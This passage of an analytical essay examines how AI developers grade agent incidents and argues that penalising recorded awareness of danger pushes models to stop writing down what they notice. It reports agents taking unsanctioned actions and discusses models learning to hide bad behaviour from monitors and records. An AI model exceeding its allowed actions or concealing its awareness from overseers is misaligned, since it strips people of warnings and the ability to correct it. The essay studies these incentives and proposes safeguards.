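The developers' reports of 2026 mix the two approaches. They mostly give frequency and damage in numbers and describe fault in words, as in OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's first report on its own incidents. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 scores kinds of conduct numerically, and Anthropic's later investigation does the same for biased reasoning, which comes closer to a grade of fault.

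Frequencies in such reports depend heavily on opportunity. Anthropic's July count, which covered several Claude models, works out to about one run in 23,500, partly because few of the runs could reach an outside system. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about one run in five when the UK AI Security Institute gave it access to the live internet. Severity scores have a similar weakness, since the harm depends on what happened to be within the agent's reach. A grade of fault depends less on such luck, which is a reason to report it beside the numbers even though it is harder to establish.

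### When noticing a danger counts against a model

If a harm is graded as worse because the system knew of the danger, a developer's record improves when its models stop writing down what they notice. Suppose a model does harm in 100 runs and was aware of the danger in 60 of them. If each aware harm counts as 10 points and each unaware one as 2, the developer's total is 680. If the model had written down nothing about the danger, all 100 harms would be counted as unaware and the total would be 200, even though the harm and the model's awareness were the same.

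| Share of noticed dangers that the model writes down | Harms recorded as aware | Harms recorded as unaware | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54 | 46 | 632 |
| 25% | 15 | 85 | 320 |

The score nearly halves, although the model does the same things. The result is worse for safety, because the developer has lost most of its warnings. This can happen unintentionally if a team that wants a lower score keeps the training changes that reduce it.

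Public opinion may push the same way. If people blame a robot less when it explains itself, as Danaher reports, a company that wants its robot blamed has a reason not to let it explain itself. A lawyer might also prefer a transcript that doesn't show the agent saw the danger, especially if a court could treat the agent's knowledge as the company's.

A developer could choose not to train on the grades. Shah and colleagues similarly suggest using monitors to watch a model in training, but perhaps not as a training signal, because the system could learn to hide bad behaviour rather than stop it. Keeping the grades out of training removes the most direct pressure but not all of it. If a company trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest knowing harms, it may still be choosing the one that says the least.

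Another reply is that a developer could publish the total number of harms before breaking it down by grade, so that a shift from "aware" to "unaware" would not improve the headline figure. But regulators and newspapers will still treat knowing harm as more alarming, with some justification, so developers will still be tempted to reduce the number of harms graded "aware".

Aviation offers a partial model. American pilots who promptly report their own violations to a confidential NASA scheme can usually avoid a penalty if the violation was inadvertent. The scheme collects information that pilots would withhold if they feared punishment. An equivalent for AI would reward a model for stating a danger, whatever it then did, and deal with the harmful act separately. Copying the exception for deliberate violations would be awkward because it would discourage the admissions that matter most.

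A duty to test would remove more of the advantage. Before release, the developer would plant dangers in realistic tasks and measure how often the model writes down the dangers it notices. The developer would need independent evidence that the model had noticed a danger, such as a change in its behavior when the danger is present. If the tests show that the model mentions 25% of the dangers it notices, then 15 recorded cases of awareness imply about 60 real ones. A model that noticed just as many dangers but mentioned fewer would receive the same estimate, so the developer would gain nothing from the missing records.

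The correction is rough. If the true share is between 20% and 30%, the estimate ranges from 50 to 75 cases. A model may also be more forthcoming in a test than in actual use. The correction applies to a whole set of incidents, so it can't show which of the 85 silent runs were reckless.

If a developer runs no such tests, reviewers could presume that a silent model noticed any danger it was able to recognise. This would sometimes be unfair to a model that was merely careless, but the developer could rebut the presumption by testing. A criminal court could not convict a person on such a presumption, but nobody goes to prison because of an incident record, so reviewers can place the burden on the developer, which is able to run the tests.
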